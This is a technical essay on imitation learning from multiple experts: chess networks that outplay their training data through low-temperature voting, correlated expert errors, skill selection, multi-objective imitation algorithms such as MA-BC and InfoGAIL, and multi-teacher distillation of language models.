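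Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for specialists who are perfect in their own area and act at random elsewhere. The result holds in theory for any number of areas, but many areas would require a lot of data in practice. With 100 specialists and ten possible moves, the right move gets 10.9 percent of the labels and each wrong one gets 9.9 percent, so telling them apart reliably would take roughly 20,000 labels for the same situation.

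### Weak players and a stronger learner

The effect first appeared in Maia, a set of nine neural networks that imitate chess players, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that each network plays above the level of its training data. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. In a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) write that the main inspiration for the study was a Maia network that trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 and reached a rating of about 1500.

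Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, an online chess server where the average rating is around 1500. They trained one network only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games between players rated up to 1300, and a third on games between players rated up to 1500. Each network learned to predict the next character in games written as text, which did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

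Each learner then played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three levels, rated about 1550, 1840 and 2140 on Lichess. A learner lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the learners trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, though another passage in the paper puts the first learner nearer 1450. Both surpassed their experts only at low temperatures. The learner trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its experts at any temperature.

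These ratings are rough because most of the information comes from the 100 games against the weakest of the three opponents. A player rated 1450 should score about 36 percent against that opponent, 10 percent against the next and 2 percent against the strongest. Still, a gap of 450 or 500 points over the best player in the data is too large to be explained by rating error.

The vote also takes place one character at a time, so the move with the most support can lose. Suppose three knight moves have 15 percent each and one queen move has 30 percent, with the rest spread thinly among other moves. Knight moves all start with N, which therefore has 45 percent in total. The learner writes N and then plays a knight move, which has half the support of the queen move.

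### Where the improvement comes from

To find out where the low temperature helped, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the learner trained on the weakest players had played at temperature 0.001 against the lowest level of Stockfish. In every position, they sampled 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish's evaluation to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning (%) | Gain over temperature 1 (points) | Moves that match Stockfish's first choice (%) |
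|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80 | – | 22.61 |
| 0.75 | 38.79 | 0.99 | 25.08 |
| 0.001 | 39.95 | 2.15 | 29.61 |

The gain came mostly from a few positions with large improvements, some over 5 points, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents blunders. In many positions several moves are about equally good, so it doesn't matter which one wins the vote, but in a few, most players see that the queen is under attack and outvote those who don't. Even at the lowest temperature, the learner chose Stockfish's top move less than a third of the time.

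Part of the gain may come from removing the network's own errors rather than the experts'. A network's probabilities are never exact, so sampling at temperature 1 sometimes produces a bad move that hardly any player would have made. A low temperature removes those moves too. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), ten versions of a chess network differed by up to about 670 rating points when they sampled their moves, and those that concentrated their probability on fewer moves played better. The spread was only about 30 points in a tournament where the models always played their top move, so testing a policy only by sampling can make it look much weaker than it is.

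### Why did the third learner fail?

Zhang and colleagues think that the games of players rated up to 1500 were not diverse enough. They measured diversity by the normalized entropy of the moves in a position,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) / log₂ n,

where n is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players spread evenly over all of them. If there are 20 legal moves and players divide evenly among four, H is 2/4.32, or 0.46. In positions with more than 100 recorded moves, average diversity fell as the rating limit rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. On this view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way.

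The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Entropy counts all disagreement, including a choice between two good openings. Most positions after move 16 occur only once in the data, so the measure largely misses the middle of the game. The evidence also comes from only three datasets, across which diversity falls as skill rises.

All three learners also ended up near 1500, which could be the limit of a network this size that plays without seeing the board. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) provides some evidence against this. In 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, the released version of the third learner always played its most probable legal move and scored 1733 on Stockfish's own scale. Chess-GPT, a network of the same size that also reads games as text, scored 1873 in the same test. Zhang and colleagues adapted training code written by Chess-GPT's creator. So a network of this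 kind can play better than the third learner does, although the two may differ in how long they trained.

Badanin's result neither replicates nor contradicts the original. The 1733 rating is on Stockfish's scale and the players' 1500 limit is on Lichess's, so the two can't be compared. Restricting the learner to legal moves also removes one way it could lose. A proper replication would rate the learner and its experts against the same opponents.

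Plain copying does less well with strong players. Badanin also trained networks on the games of 14 top players, and the copy of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, scored 1903. The rating scales differ here too, but the copy is still clearly much weaker than Carlsen. One likely reason is that strong players calculate ahead, and a network that answers immediately can't always reproduce the result. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), a chess network predicted the moves of players rated 2300 and above better when it searched ahead than when it didn't. Voting can't restore a skill that the learner failed to copy, because it only removes errors from what the learner did copy.

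Zhang and colleagues found that a low temperature removes errors, but they say this is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts or reason in new ways. Their theory also assumes that the learner faces the same kinds of situations in testing as in training. In a further test, language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages more accurately at low temperatures. The test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so it supports the benefit of a low temperature but not transcendence itself.

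### When experts share the same mistake

If 60 percent of players fall into the same trap, an exact copy falls into it 60 percent of the time and a low-temperature copy falls into it every time. Human chess players share mistakes. Anderson and colleagues found that when a person makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. In one example, the networks predict that players choose a tempting but bad pawn move until they are rated about 1500, so weaker players would also choose it if they voted on the move.

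*Odds Law* (2026) states the limit precisely. Let p(S) be the chance that a voter is right under the shared circumstances S, such as a position with a trap in it. If voters err independently once S is fixed, then as their number grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches

P[p(S) < 1/2].

Suppose that 80 percent of positions are ordinary and 20 percent contain a trap:

| Position | One voter right (%) | Majority of five right (%) | Majority of a very large group right (%) |
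|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 83.7 | 100 |
| Trap | 20 | 5.8 | 0 |
| All positions | 60 | 68.1 | 80 |

Each voter is right 60 percent of the time overall, as in the earlier example, and five voters together give almost the same result as they did there. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy would approach 100 percent if the voters were independent. Here it approaches only 80 percent, because every additional voter makes the group more certain to fall into the trap.

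By a related formula, if any two votes have a correlation of γ, n voters are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The formula measures only how stable the vote is, not whether its result is correct.

Language models are a good example of experts that make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best model was right 90.5 percent of the time and the majority vote 84.3 percent, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. When several models were wrong about a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so a plurality had no advantage over a majority.

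Better models don't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or architecture. Designers can still allow for shared errors they can't remove. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of such errors to the votes of 28 language models, and used it to choose how many votes to require when wrongly accepting an answer is worse than wrongly rejecting one, or the reverse.

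### Experts who write mostly about what they know

Copying can still work when most people are wrong about a subject, as long as they say little about it. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this *skill selection* in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They call the voting effect *skill denoising* and add a third route, *skill generalization*, in which the learner combines knowledge from different experts.

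They tested all three with an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as who governs a certain country. Simulated experts held some true and some false beliefs about this world and wrote short paragraphs stating them. A small language model was trained on the paragraphs and then had to complete the true facts.

In the denoising test, every expert wrote about everything. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, a learner that always gave its most probable answer was right more than 80 percent of the time. When it sampled at temperature 1 instead, its accuracy stayed near that of a single expert. The right answer is usually the most common one because about 20 experts name the right person, while the other 80 spread their errors over many names.

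Skill selection drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to label every situation. For two experts a and b, let g_a(s) and g_b(s) be their shares of the data on situation s, which add up to 1. Write w = g_a − g_b for the difference in share and d = r_a − r_b for the difference in expected reward. The exact copy then earns

g_a · r_a + g_b · r_b = (r_a + r_b)/2 + w · d/2.

Averaged over all test situations, this is (R_a + R_b)/2 + E[w · d]/2. The better expert earns (R_a + R_b)/2 + |R_a − R_b|/2. The copy therefore beats both experts exactly when

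E[w · d] > |R_a − R_b|.

Abreu and colleagues' theorem requires only that E[w · d] be positive, which is necessary but not sufficient. The two inequalities in their proof together give the exact condition. If both experts always supply equal shares, w is zero everywhere and the condition can't hold, which recovers the earlier bound.

Suppose a lawyer scores 0.9 on law and 0.3 on cryptography, a cryptographer scores the reverse, and each supplies 80 percent of the data on their own subject. The test questions are split evenly between the two subjects. Both experts average 0.6, so the right-hand side is zero, while E[w · d] is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. At temperature 1 and without any vote, the copy scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 on both subjects, which is higher than either expert's average.

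Suppose instead that the lawyer scores 0.9 on law and 0.7 on cryptography, and the cryptographer scores 0.3 and 0.8. E[w · d] is positive, at 0.21, but the lawyer scores 0.25 higher overall. The copy again scores 0.78, slightly below the lawyer's 0.8. When one expert is much better overall, the copy can outperform that expert only if the other's data helps often enough to outweigh the errors it adds.

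A low temperature can add to the gain. If each expert always gives the same answer to the same question, the lawyer's answers on law outnumber the cryptographer's four to one, so a low-temperature learner always gives the lawyer's answer and scores 0.9. But this gain depends on the more skilled expert supplying most of the data on each subject. If each expert instead supplied 80 percent of the data on the subject they know less well, the exact copy would score 0.42 and the low-temperature copy 0.3.

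Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing their facts into 5,000 subject areas. Each expert knew 1 or 10 percent of all the facts, concentrated in certain areas. An expert who was right about a share x of an area wrote a fact from it with probability αx + (1 − α). An expert writes about an area with x = 0.9 nine times as often as about one with x = 0.1 when α = 1, but only 3.3 times as often when α = 0.8. Accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect, even when each knew only 1 percent of the facts.

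Non-experts often share misconceptions, which was the motive for this test. But according to the paper, each expert's false beliefs were drawn separately at random. The high accuracy may therefore be partly due to the errors being scattered, and the test doesn't show how well selection works when many experts share a mistake. The condition for two experts suggests that it would work as long as the people who hold the misconception write little about the subject.

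### Combining facts that no expert combined

Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film and another knows which awards that writer won. Neither can say which awards the film's writer won. A learner trained on both has the necessary facts, but they may never have appeared together in its training data.

To test this, Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on six million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 two-step facts in which a single expert knew both steps. Answering the test questions required one step from each of two experts.

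| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 20 |
| Standard training | 34 |
| More varied wording of the single facts | 37 |
| Naming the intermediate entity before answering | over 60 |

The learner knew nearly all the single facts, so most of its failures came from not combining them. Abreu and colleagues argue that a learner should tend to combine single facts rather than memorize two-step ones once combining is simpler. Memorizing the two-step facts takes 80,000 entries, while combining takes one entry for each of the 54,500 single facts plus some fixed overhead. The learner should therefore combine unless that overhead exceeds 25,500 entries. An accuracy of 34 percent suggests that the network's bias toward simple solutions is much weaker than they assume, though accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples.

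Naming the intermediate entity, here the film's writer, worked best because it splits the question into two simpler questions, each of which some expert could have answered. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization back into selection. They also note that their three routes don't cover discovering entirely new skills.

### Learners that don't copy exactly

The bound on mixtures assumes that the learner reproduces its labels perfectly, which real learners don't do. An imperfect learner can outperform the expert it copies, even with a single expert and no change of temperature. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarizes several proofs of this. In these proofs, a larger learner learns the consistent pattern in its labels before it fits the scattered errors, so stopping training early can keep it from learning the errors.

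Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a learner can reach a lower error than its expert in two cases of regression with a penalty on large coefficients. In the first, the expert used too small a penalty and fitted noise, and the learner compensates with a suitable penalty of its own. In the second, the learner's penalty suits the true pattern more closely than the expert's did. In a third result, the learner takes the easy features of the task from the expert and gets harder ones, which the expert can't represent, from its own earlier training.

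The third result is the only one in which the learner gains something the expert lacked. Early stopping and penalties help against errors that look like noise, but not against consistent ones. If a driver always takes a certain bend too wide, the learner will copy that error too.

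## What if experts disagree because they want different things?

Voting, scoring labels and estimating skill all assume that each situation has a best action and that an expert who chooses another is mistaken. If one expert wants to drive fast and another wants to drive cautiously, there may be no single best action.

Suppose three roads lead to the same town, and each trip earns separate points for speed and safety.

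| Road | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1 | 0 |
| Back road | 0 | 1 |
| Ring road | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The fast driver cares only about speed and always takes the highway, while the cautious driver cares only about safety and always takes the back road. Both are right by their own standards. Their policies are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.

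A learner that copies both drivers takes each one's road half the time and averages 0.5 on both rewards, so the ring road scores higher on both. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues use these rewards in their proof that pooling can backfire, and more data doesn't change the result. A low temperature doesn't help much, because the learner then follows whichever driver supplied more recordings.

### Separate policies that share data

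An alternative is to train one policy per driver. This avoids bad compromises but wastes data, because each driver must supply enough recordings to cover every state, including the many where both would do the same thing.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' algorithm MA-BC, short for Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning, avoids both problems in three steps:

1. Mark a state as contested if the recordings show two experts taking different actions there.
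2. Put the data from all other states into a shared dataset.
3. For each expert, train a policy by behavior cloning on the shared dataset plus that expert's own data.

Here is how this works with five states:

| State | Fast driver's data | Cautious driver's data | Fast policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Amber light | Go | Stop | Go | Stop |
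| Slow truck ahead | Overtake | Follow | Overtake | Follow |
| Closed level crossing | None | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Open highway | Speed up | None | Speed up | Speed up |

The drivers disagree about the amber light and the truck, so each policy learns those cases only from its own driver. The level crossing has no label from the fast driver, so MA-BC trains the fast policy on the cautious driver's label there.

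Borrowing the fast driver's label goes wrong on the open highway, where the cautious driver would have kept a steady speed but no recording shows it. Once a recording does, the state becomes contested and the fast driver's label drops out of the cautious policy's data.

The same thing happened in an experiment with a simulated submarine, where one expert saved time and the other sought the most valuable treasure. With five recordings from each, the time-saving policy in four places borrowed actions that led it away from the nearest treasure. With 50 recordings from each, it did this in only one of the four.

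MA-BC also comes with a guarantee. Let N be the total number of labels and Nᵢ the number from expert i. Let A be the number of states where all the experts' policies agree, and K the number where they don't. Then no policy can beat policy i's expected result on every objective by more than

εᵢ = (Cᵢ · A/N + K/Nᵢ) / (e(1 − γ)²),

where e is about 2.718 and γ is the discount factor. Cᵢ measures how poorly the pooled data cover the agreed states that expert i visits. It is 1 if all the experts visit those states equally often, and at worst it is N/Nᵢ.

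Suppose there are 1,000 states, 50 of them contested, and each expert provides n labels. Training separately replaces the expression in the first pair of parentheses with 1,000/n. With C = 1, MA-BC reduces that to 525/n for two experts and 145/n for ten. With the worst C, it is again 1,000/n, because the other experts never visit some state that expert i needs. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that imitates each expert from recordings alone can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

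The number of labels required is still large in absolute terms. With γ = 0.99, where the total reward can reach 100, reducing ε to 1 would take about 1.9 million labels from each of two experts.

In three simulated grid worlds, the pooled learner never reached the set of Pareto-optimal results. Separate policies did, and MA-BC did so with less data. MA-BC's advantage grew when more varied starting positions made the experts' routes overlap more, as the formula predicts.

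One of these worlds is a maze with a long stem and a fork, with gold at the end of one branch and a gem at the end of the other. Every move in the stem, including the fork, carries a 10 percent risk of death. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues say that the experts disagree only at the fork, but this can't explain why pooling did so badly, because a learner would toss a coin once at the fork and then collect one prize or the other, which is Pareto-optimal.

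The more likely reason is that the recordings start anywhere in the maze, so the gold expert sometimes has to walk back out of the gem branch. A learner that copies both experts can therefore turn around inside a branch and cross the dangerous fork again. If it tossed a fair coin in every cell, its chance of getting from the fork to either prize would fall from 90 percent to 45 percent. The actual drop is probably smaller, because the data in each branch mostly lead toward the prize at its end.

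A version for continuous states, tested on a simulated drone, borrows a label if both the state and the action are close enough to those in one of the expert's state-action pairs. A generous tolerance helped when data were scarce but hurt when they were plentiful. This version has no guarantee, and its borrowing errors don't reliably correct themselves. The researchers also used the experts' true controllers to calculate how close the actions had to be, and nobody has such controllers for human drivers.

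MA-BC requires recordings that identify the driver. If they don't, a variant links contested actions that occur in the same drive. A drive that includes both going at the amber light and overtaking the truck suggests that the same driver does both. With three or more experts, however, the variant requires that no two of them take the same action in any contested state. Three drivers can't meet that condition at an amber light if the only options are to stop and to go.

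### Inferring a hidden style

Another approach treats style as a hidden variable and lets the learner discover it. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, the learner drives in a simulator while a second network learns to distinguish its state-action pairs from the experts'. The learner improves by making the pairs harder to tell apart.

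GAIL has no mechanism for keeping styles separate. When the experts passed another car on either the left or the right, GAIL's learner passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues suspect that this happened because the second network scores single moments rather than the whole maneuver.

InfoGAIL draws a code c at the start of each drive, for example 0 or 1, and keeps it until the end. A third network Q tries to guess the code from the learner's driving, and the learner earns a bonus of

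E[ln Q(c | s, a)] + H(c),

where H(c) is the entropy of the code, or 0.69 for two equally likely codes. If the learner drives the same way under both codes, the best guess is 50–50 and the bonus is zero. If each code produces a recognizable way of driving, the bonus rises to 0.69. The learner therefore gains by giving each code its own style, while the second network keeps both styles close to what the experts did.

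In the passing task, the policy learned to pass on the left with one code and on the right with the other. Without any labels, the third network assigned 81.9 percent of the experts' state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 90.8 percent for a network trained on labels. InfoGAIL's policy also drove slightly further than the human expert before crashing, but that test used no code and added a reward for speed, so it isn't evidence for hidden styles.

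The designer has to choose the number of codes in advance. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) removes that requirement. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behavior. The paper's method first turns each drive into a list of numbers, so that similar drives get similar lists. It then links each drive to its nearest neighbors, treats tightly linked groups as styles, and infers one reward for each group. It grouped behaviors and recovered rewards better than a descendant of InfoGAIL that needs the number of styles in advance. It can also add a new style without retraining from scratch.

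Drivers with different styles may still have the same goal, though. Those who pass on the left and those who pass on the right could end up in separate groups with different rewards, even if they all only want to get past. Li and colleagues also include level of expertise among the hidden factors, so a code could separate beginners from skilled drivers.

If people can label the styles, the learner doesn't have to infer them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) turns these labels into a reward and prioritizes matching the style over doing the task well.

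### When either action will do

Some disagreements between experts don't need to be resolved. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2020) describes two experts who recommend different optimal actions. A learner that imitates both gives each action a probability of 0.5.

This is a problem for learners that save the experts' time by querying them only when uncertainty is high. Uncertainty is commonly measured by the entropy of the learner's action probabilities, which here is 1 bit. A learner that has correctly learned that the experts differ will still have an entropy of 1 bit after a million answers, so it will keep querying them.

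Nguyen and Daumé split this uncertainty into randomness within each expert and disagreement between experts. If one driver always goes left and the other always goes right, the randomness is 0 bits and the disagreement is 1 bit. If both drivers choose by tossing a coin, the randomness is 1 bit and the disagreement is 0. Neither part shrinks with more data.

The learner's uncertainty about its own model should shrink during training, but estimating it takes many samples. With too few, the estimate picks up the experts' disagreement and can even rise. In a small grid world, it took about 50 samples per estimate before the estimated uncertainty began to fall.

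The APIL algorithm decides whether to ask an expert for help by predicting the learner's progress. Each time the learner asks, the expert supplies an action and the remaining distance to the goal. APIL uses these distances to train a second policy that asks for help only where the learner is unlikely to make substantial progress alone. Substantial progress means finishing about as close to the goal as the experts do, or at some point at least halving the distance to the goal.

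In the grid world, every route reaches the goal, so the right number of questions is zero. Only APIL learned this with all four kinds of experts tested. A harder task was to follow written directions through photographs of real buildings:

| Method | Success, one consistent expert (%) | Steps with a question (%) | Success, two differing experts (%) | Steps with a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
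| DAgger | 35.2 | 100 | 34.5 | 100 |
| Ask when actions are uncertain | 29.6 | 27.1 | 33.8 | 34.5 |
| APIL | 35.2 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 29.6 |

APIL matched DAgger's success while asking less than a third as many questions, and it asked hardly any more when experts disagreed. The test involved only mild disagreement, though, with an average of 1.6 acceptable actions per step. Nguyen and Daumé also acknowledge that the distance to the goal can be hard to estimate accurately in the real world.

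APIL suits experts who share a goal and differ only in how they reach it. The highway and the back road both lead to town, so a learner that checks only whether it arrives would accept either. A passenger who prefers the back road because it is safer could end up on the highway.

### Averaging goals instead of actions

A learner can also combine the experts' goals first and choose an action afterward. Suppose the two drivers at the stationary car rate their options like this:

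| Option | First driver | Second driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Pass on the right | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Drive straight ahead | −100 | −100 | −100 |

The learner passes on the right. Averaging the drivers' steering angles would steer the learner into the car, because an angle carries no information about what lies between left and right. Averaging their ratings keeps that information, because both drivers rate a crash at −100 and the average is also −100.

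If we weight speed and safety equally, the highway and the back road each score 0.5 and the ring road scores 0.83. The learner therefore takes the ring road, which neither driver took.

But the learner has to know the drivers' goals on a common scale. Multiplying all of one driver's ratings by ten wouldn't change that driver's behavior, but it would let that driver dominate the average. And if the goals really differ, the result is a compromise that may suit neither driver.

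Averaging goals makes most sense when the experts share an underlying goal and each has a slightly distorted version of it. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study this case. They describe each action by a list of features φ(s, a), such as progress and comfort, and assume that expert i has the reward

rᵢ(s, a) = wᵢ · φ(s, a), with wᵢ = w\* + ηᵢ.

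Here w\* holds the common weights and ηᵢ is expert i's random deviation from them, independent of the others'. Each expert acts perfectly according to their own weights. If the deviations average to zero, a learner that could observe the experts' weights would recover w\* by averaging them, just as averaging cancels independent steering errors.

The learner sees only behavior, so Noothigattu and colleagues average the experts' *feature expectations* instead of their weights. A policy's feature expectations are the total discounted amounts of each feature that it collects on average. Rewards are linear in the features, so two policies with the same totals earn the same reward under any weights, including the unknown w\*. Two existing inverse reinforcement learning algorithms can find a policy whose totals match the experts' average. Measured by the common goal, that policy earns about as much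 reward as choosing one expert at random for each drive and following that expert throughout.

This guarantee requires many experts. With five features and γ = 0.9, total reward can't exceed about 22, and keeping the error within 1 with 95 percent confidence requires about 133,000 experts, according to the formula.

Following a random expert can also do worse than the best policy. If the deviations are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and there are d features, the expected loss is at most proportional to dσ, and adding more experts doesn't reduce it.

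In the worst case, no algorithm can do better than this mixture, even with unlimited recordings. The proof uses a single state with three actions and two possible common goals. Exactly a third of the experts choose each action under either goal, so the recordings are the same even though the best action differs.

The learner can often do better, at least in problems with a single state. Noothigattu and colleagues search for common weights that would produce the observed share of experts choosing each action. They tested this with 500 simulated experts, one balanced action and two lopsided ones, much like the ring road, the highway and the back road. The balanced action was best for the common goal, but small deviations could push most experts toward a lopsided one, in which case a vote picks the wrong action. The search found the balanced action practically every time, unless the deviations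 were very large or almost no expert would choose it. The method relies on knowing the features and on the deviations being normally distributed.

### Different goals or different skill?

So far we have assumed that the cautious driver is a good driver who values safety. The same recordings would also fit a poor driver who avoids the highway because merging is difficult.

MA-BC assumes that every expert is Pareto-optimal, so it would preserve the poor driver's habits as a style. Pan and colleagues' LEOS-IL assumes a single optimal policy, so if two good drivers had different goals, it would have to treat at least one of them as less skilled. Either assumption can explain why one driver always takes the highway and another always takes the back road, and more recordings of the same trips would not show which assumption is right.

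Recordings from other situations can help a little. Someone who stops at amber lights for safety will probably also keep a long distance behind trucks, while random slips wouldn't form such a pattern. But a driver who overestimates braking distances would also do both, by mistake.

Measured results are more informative. Suppose the fast driver averages 30 minutes per trip and four emergency stops per hundred trips, while the cautious one averages 40 minutes and one stop. Each is better on one measure, so different goals are a reasonable explanation. A third driver who takes 45 minutes and makes six stops is worse than the other two on both measures, which suggests a lack of skill. But the third driver may be saving fuel, which nobody measured.

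If the drivers are available, the designer can ask each to drive the way the other does. A cautious driver who can match the fast one's time without extra emergency stops probably chose to go slowly. One who can't may lack the skill, but might still prefer the back road after learning to merge.

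## Should a language model with several teachers follow one or average them?

Companies that build language models often train separate specialists, for example one for math and one for code, and then use them to teach a single model all of their skills. On each question, this model can follow one teacher or combine several. In a direct comparison with five training runs per method, following the right teacher clearly beat weighting all the teachers equally.

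### Copying a teacher one token at a time

The usual method is *on-policy distillation*, which repeats four steps:

1. The learner writes an answer to a question, one token at a time.
2. The teacher reads the answer. At every position, it gives a probability for each possible next token, but it writes nothing itself.
3. Each token in the answer earns a reward of ln(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability for that token and p is the learner's.
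4. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

If the learner gave a token 20 percent and the teacher gives it 40, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. The reward falls to zero as the two probabilities become equal. Averaged over the tokens that the learner might write, this procedure minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)),

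which is zero only when the learner's distribution matches the teacher's.

This is imitation learning. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the question plus the text so far, and the action as the next token, which is then added to the text. The procedure closely resembles DAgger, except that each label is a set of probabilities instead of a single action.

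### One teacher per question or several per token

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, distinguish two ways to use several teachers. *Routing* sends each question to one specialist, which scores the whole answer. *Aggregation* combines several teachers' scores for the same token.

Tokens have no numerical mean, so a learner can't average them as it could steering angles. Aggregation methods usually average the teachers' log-probabilities or sum KL divergences, and both amount to multiplying the teachers' distributions. For a learner's distribution p and teachers' distributions qₖ, with weights wₖ that sum to one, Σₖ wₖ KL(p ‖ qₖ) is smallest when p(v) is proportional to the product of the qₖ(v), each raised to the power wₖ.

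Suppose a question needs both math and code, and the answer can start with one of three tokens:

| First token | Math teacher (%) | Code teacher (%) | Equal mixture (%) | Equal-weight product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let | 55 | 1 | 28 | 12.6 |
| First | 44 | 44 | 44 | 74.8 |
| def | 1 | 55 | 28 | 12.6 |

The product gives three quarters of the probability to "First", which is neither teacher's top choice. That word may be a sensible opening, or it may only postpone the choice between a derivation and a program.

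Aggregation also lets one teacher outweigh another. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, one math teacher came from a larger base model than the learner's, so its scores also reflected traits unrelated to its math training. Its contribution to the combined target was 5.2 times as large as the other teacher's. Measuring each teacher against its own base model reduced that ratio to 1.44. With this correction, adding a third teacher raised the math score by 4.40 points, compared with 0.43 without it, although the score on science and instruction following fell by about 2 points. The study tests how to build the target and doesn't compare routing with aggregation on the same questions.

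Large developers seem to favor routing. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, trained six specialists from one internal model and routed each question to one of them. According to *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers and Kimi K3 from nine.

### How often do the teachers disagree?

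Gao and colleagues trained three teachers, for math, code and instruction following, from the same 3-billion-parameter model, and routed each question to the correct teacher. The resulting learner scored 28.05, while three separate learners with one teacher each averaged 31.55 in their own fields. Contradictions between the teachers were an obvious possible explanation for the lower score.

To test this, the researchers had all three teachers score every token that the learner wrote. They measured disagreement by

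c = (highest log-probability among the teachers) − (lowest log-probability).

They counted a token as a conflict when c exceeded 1 nat, meaning that one teacher gave it at least 2.7 times the probability another did. The average c was 0.126 nats, a ratio of about 1.13, and only 0.62 percent of tokens passed the threshold. The share was 3.9 percent in instruction following and 0.31 percent in math.

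This measure covers only tokens the learner wrote. In the example above, c is 4.0 if the learner writes "Let" but zero if it writes "First", even though the teachers' top choices differ in both cases.

A small share of tokens can also provide most of the useful training signal. In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2026), a learner with one math teacher trained on fewer than 1.5 percent of its tokens, those to which the teacher gave a much higher probability than the learner did. It scored 64.5, compared with 64.1 for ordinary distillation on all tokens. However, the paper selected tokens by the gap between teacher and learner, not by gaps between teachers.

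Gao and colleagues therefore also changed the training. Ignoring the 1, 5 or 20 percent of tokens with the most disagreement lowered the score by 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75 points, respectively. In another test, they averaged the three teachers' log-probabilities wherever c was at most 1 and kept the routed teacher elsewhere, which lowered the score by 0.83 points.

Averaging teachers that nearly agree can dilute what the specialist has to teach. Suppose the math teacher gives a token 60 percent and the other two still give it 40, as the original model did. The disagreement is only 0.41 nats, so the method averages, and the target drops from 60 percent to about 46, which removes most of what the math teacher added. This may explain the loss, though the experiment doesn't test it directly. The experiment also provides little evidence about averaging teachers that strongly disagree, because the method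 followed the routed teacher in those cases.

### Short answers received 1 percent of the training

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to how much training each field received. Their loss weighted every token equally, and math and code answers averaged about 10,500 tokens, while instruction-following answers averaged 409. As a result, instruction following supplied only 0.99 percent of the tokens, although it made up 20.3 percent of the questions. It also fell furthest behind, scoring 6.16 points below a learner that had only the instruction-following teacher. The equivalent gap in math was 1.89 points.

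Open-MOPD makes three changes. It reweights the tokens so that each field starts with a third of the loss, which makes an instruction-following token count about 48 times as much as a math or code token. It then shifts weight toward fields where the learner is still far from that field's teacher. Finally, it recalculates the learner's probabilities before each update instead of reusing the ones from when the answer was generated.

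The score rose to 31.24, close to the separate learners' 31.55. Part of the gain came from a different batch setup, which raised the score to 29.28 before any of the three changes. The changes then added about 2 points without resolving any disagreement between teachers, which is good evidence that unequal training was the larger problem in this experiment.

### Where conflict was costly

Adding medicine gave a very different result. In *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter learner that started with a medical score of 41.0. With only a medical teacher, it reached 47.9. When the same training also included math questions routed to a second teacher, the medical score ended at 39.5. With code instead of math, it ended at 40.8, and both scores were below where it started. The math and code scores did not suffer, and those two fields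 worked well together.

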